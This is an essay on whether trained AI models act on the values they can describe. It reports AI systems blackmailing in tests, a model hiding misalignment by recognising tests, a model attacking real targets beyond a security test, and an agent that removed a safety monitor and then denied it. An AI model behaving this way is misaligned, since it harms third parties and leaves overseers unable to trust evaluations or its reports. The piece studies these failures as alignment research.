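| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
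| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the model barely improved, even though every example showed an AI resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests. To get the better results in the third row, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the examples an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, so the trained model learned only from the more thoughtful responses.

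The result in the last row is more impressive because the advice was so unlike the tests. A user described a dilemma, and the AI only had to discuss it, not act. Training on this advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios that imitated the tests. The model also did better than the others in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

Most of the benefit came from one step, in which the AI reread the relevant section of the constitution after drafting its advice and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Nobody had defined the constitution's terms for Claude, so the experiment relied on its existing grasp of words like "honest" to improve its behaviour. Unlike the circular definition of a good chess move, this method measurably changed what the model did, though a programmer of Yudkowsky's school might also call it circular.

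In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The improvements lasted when Kutasov and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

Training directly on imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5.

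Yudkowsky's idea of greedy reductionism fits this result well, because the training substituted one computable part of good behaviour, resisting temptation in these scenarios, for the whole.

Sonnet 4.5 also misled its testers in another way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then found a pattern in the network's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they partly suppressed the pattern by subtracting it, the rate was about 8%.

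Training on tests sometimes improves behaviour beyond those tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents worked directly on public benchmarks, several at a time. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark they hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks at once may explain the difference from Sonnet 4.5, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that varied training generalises better. But the agents need a benchmark, so somebody must already have found a way to measure the fault.

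Those benchmarks are modest executable concepts. For example, a program can test for deception by asking a model a question neutrally, asking it again when the model has a reason to lie, and counting the contradictions. This test wouldn't catch the man with the car, because he never contradicted himself.

### Saying that something is wrong and doing it anyway

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside Claude, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from the methods that worked best after many attempts on two older models, but it makes them look more like a promising technique than a general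 solution.

The clearest example of poor generalisation occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had left the internet connected and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

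In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulated the situation and asked Mythos 5 directly what it was doing. The model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although Mythos 5 was worse.

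The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If it had sincerely believed that, its mistake would have been about facts, not values, like that of a man who fires a real gun on a film set, thinking it is a prop. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications were invalid, and AISI found that it attacked just as often when testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This suggests that a factual mistake does not explain the attacks.

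Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have the same cause as Sonnet 4.5's perfect score.

OpenAI's new Spec, published six days after these findings, partly covers this. It requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task seems to be a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects. A clear rule may help, but Mythos 5 could already identify the attack as harmful, and a model that ignores its own judgement might also ignore a rule. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and that a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

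Yudkowsky's side had long expected something like this. An AI can represent a value without acting on it, which is also why Carlsmith worries more about an AI's motives than about its skill at philosophy. The training experiments also fit this view. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the ethical advice in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it misbehaved in 22% of the tests before training on that advice.

Shannon's chess program couldn't have had this fault, because the programmer made it choose moves using the scores it calculates for positions. In a trained network, no line of code connects what the model can say about honesty to what it does, so developers have to create that connection by training and then test whether it is there.

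They can evidently strengthen it, since the rate fell from 22% to about 1%. But Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that Claude hadn't fully adopted the values it could describe. It answered differently when asked "What do you think?" than when asked "What does Claude think?" In one test scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had another name. Anthropic presumably wanted a model that wouldn't sabotage research, but the model's reluctance depended partly on what it was called, a condition nobody would have written into a definition.

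### Checking a concept in new situations

Proponents of executable philosophy also reply that people can check a concept they haven't analysed only by trying it out, and that nobody has tried the cases that matter most.

Programs that learned to play games have failed in this way. In 2023, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones, a threat it didn't detect until too late. Another program had found this weakness by searching for one. The Go program had learned from millions of games to judge which stones were safe, and in ordinary positions it did so far better than any person. Everyone could see that it was wrong in these games because Go has exact rules for who wins. If a model's concept of honesty has a similar flaw, people will notice only if they can recognise the dishonesty themselves.

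Reading a model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but may help less as models improve. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason his team now puts more effort into inspecting the network directly. Such inspection might eventually show developers which concept a model is using. This would be a kind of analysis after the fact, in which researchers look for the concept's definition inside a system that already works.

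Carlsmith thinks the demand for precision has gone too far. He discusses Yudkowsky's claim that we couldn't build a machine to maximise paperclips even if we tried. The machine would search for the objects that took the fewest resources to make and still fit its concept of a paperclip, and it would find borderline things that we wouldn't call paperclips. Having the machine ask us wouldn't solve this, since it would find equally strange borderline cases of "asking" and "saying yes". Carlsmith accepts that this can happen, but says a concept has to withstand only as much pressure as the AI will actually put on it.

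Suppose a learned test of honesty wrongly gives full marks to one draft in 10,000. An AI that writes a single draft and checks it will rarely meet such an error. An AI that searches a million drafts for the highest mark will meet about a hundred, and may well choose one. So Carlsmith prefers an AI that uses honesty as a limit on its behaviour to one that tries to be as honest as possible. He admits that this isn't a complete defence, because an AI that can't do something forbidden may look for the nearest thing its concept still allows.

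He also points out that two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest when it matters. An AI with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might be honest enough too. The attacks by Mythos 5 support him in one way, because they weren't borderline cases and the model could classify them correctly, so a more precise definition of harm wouldn't have prevented them. He still makes an exception for manipulation.

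Some researchers already think highly of the values that models have learned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), imagines choosing between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human. He calls it a close call and says he would probably pick Claude. He is using Yudkowsky's concept to compare two minds, although nobody can compute it for either of them. People often use undefined concepts this way, but he has no way to check the comparison. He also remains very worried about future models.

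Hand-written definitions haven't passed either of these tests. Nobody has written a definition of honesty or goodness that a capable AI then acted on. Shannon's program has its direct connection because a chess position is easy to describe to a machine. A programmer who defined honesty would still have to find the speaker, the beliefs and the listener in the AI's picture of the world. MIRI couldn't solve that problem even for diamonds.

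A written definition could also be unsafe in new situations, even though people could read it. They could work out what it implied for a new case, a real advantage over a trained network, but they would still have to judge whether that was what they meant. For honesty, unlike chess, they would have to rely on the same intuitions that developers now use to grade Claude.
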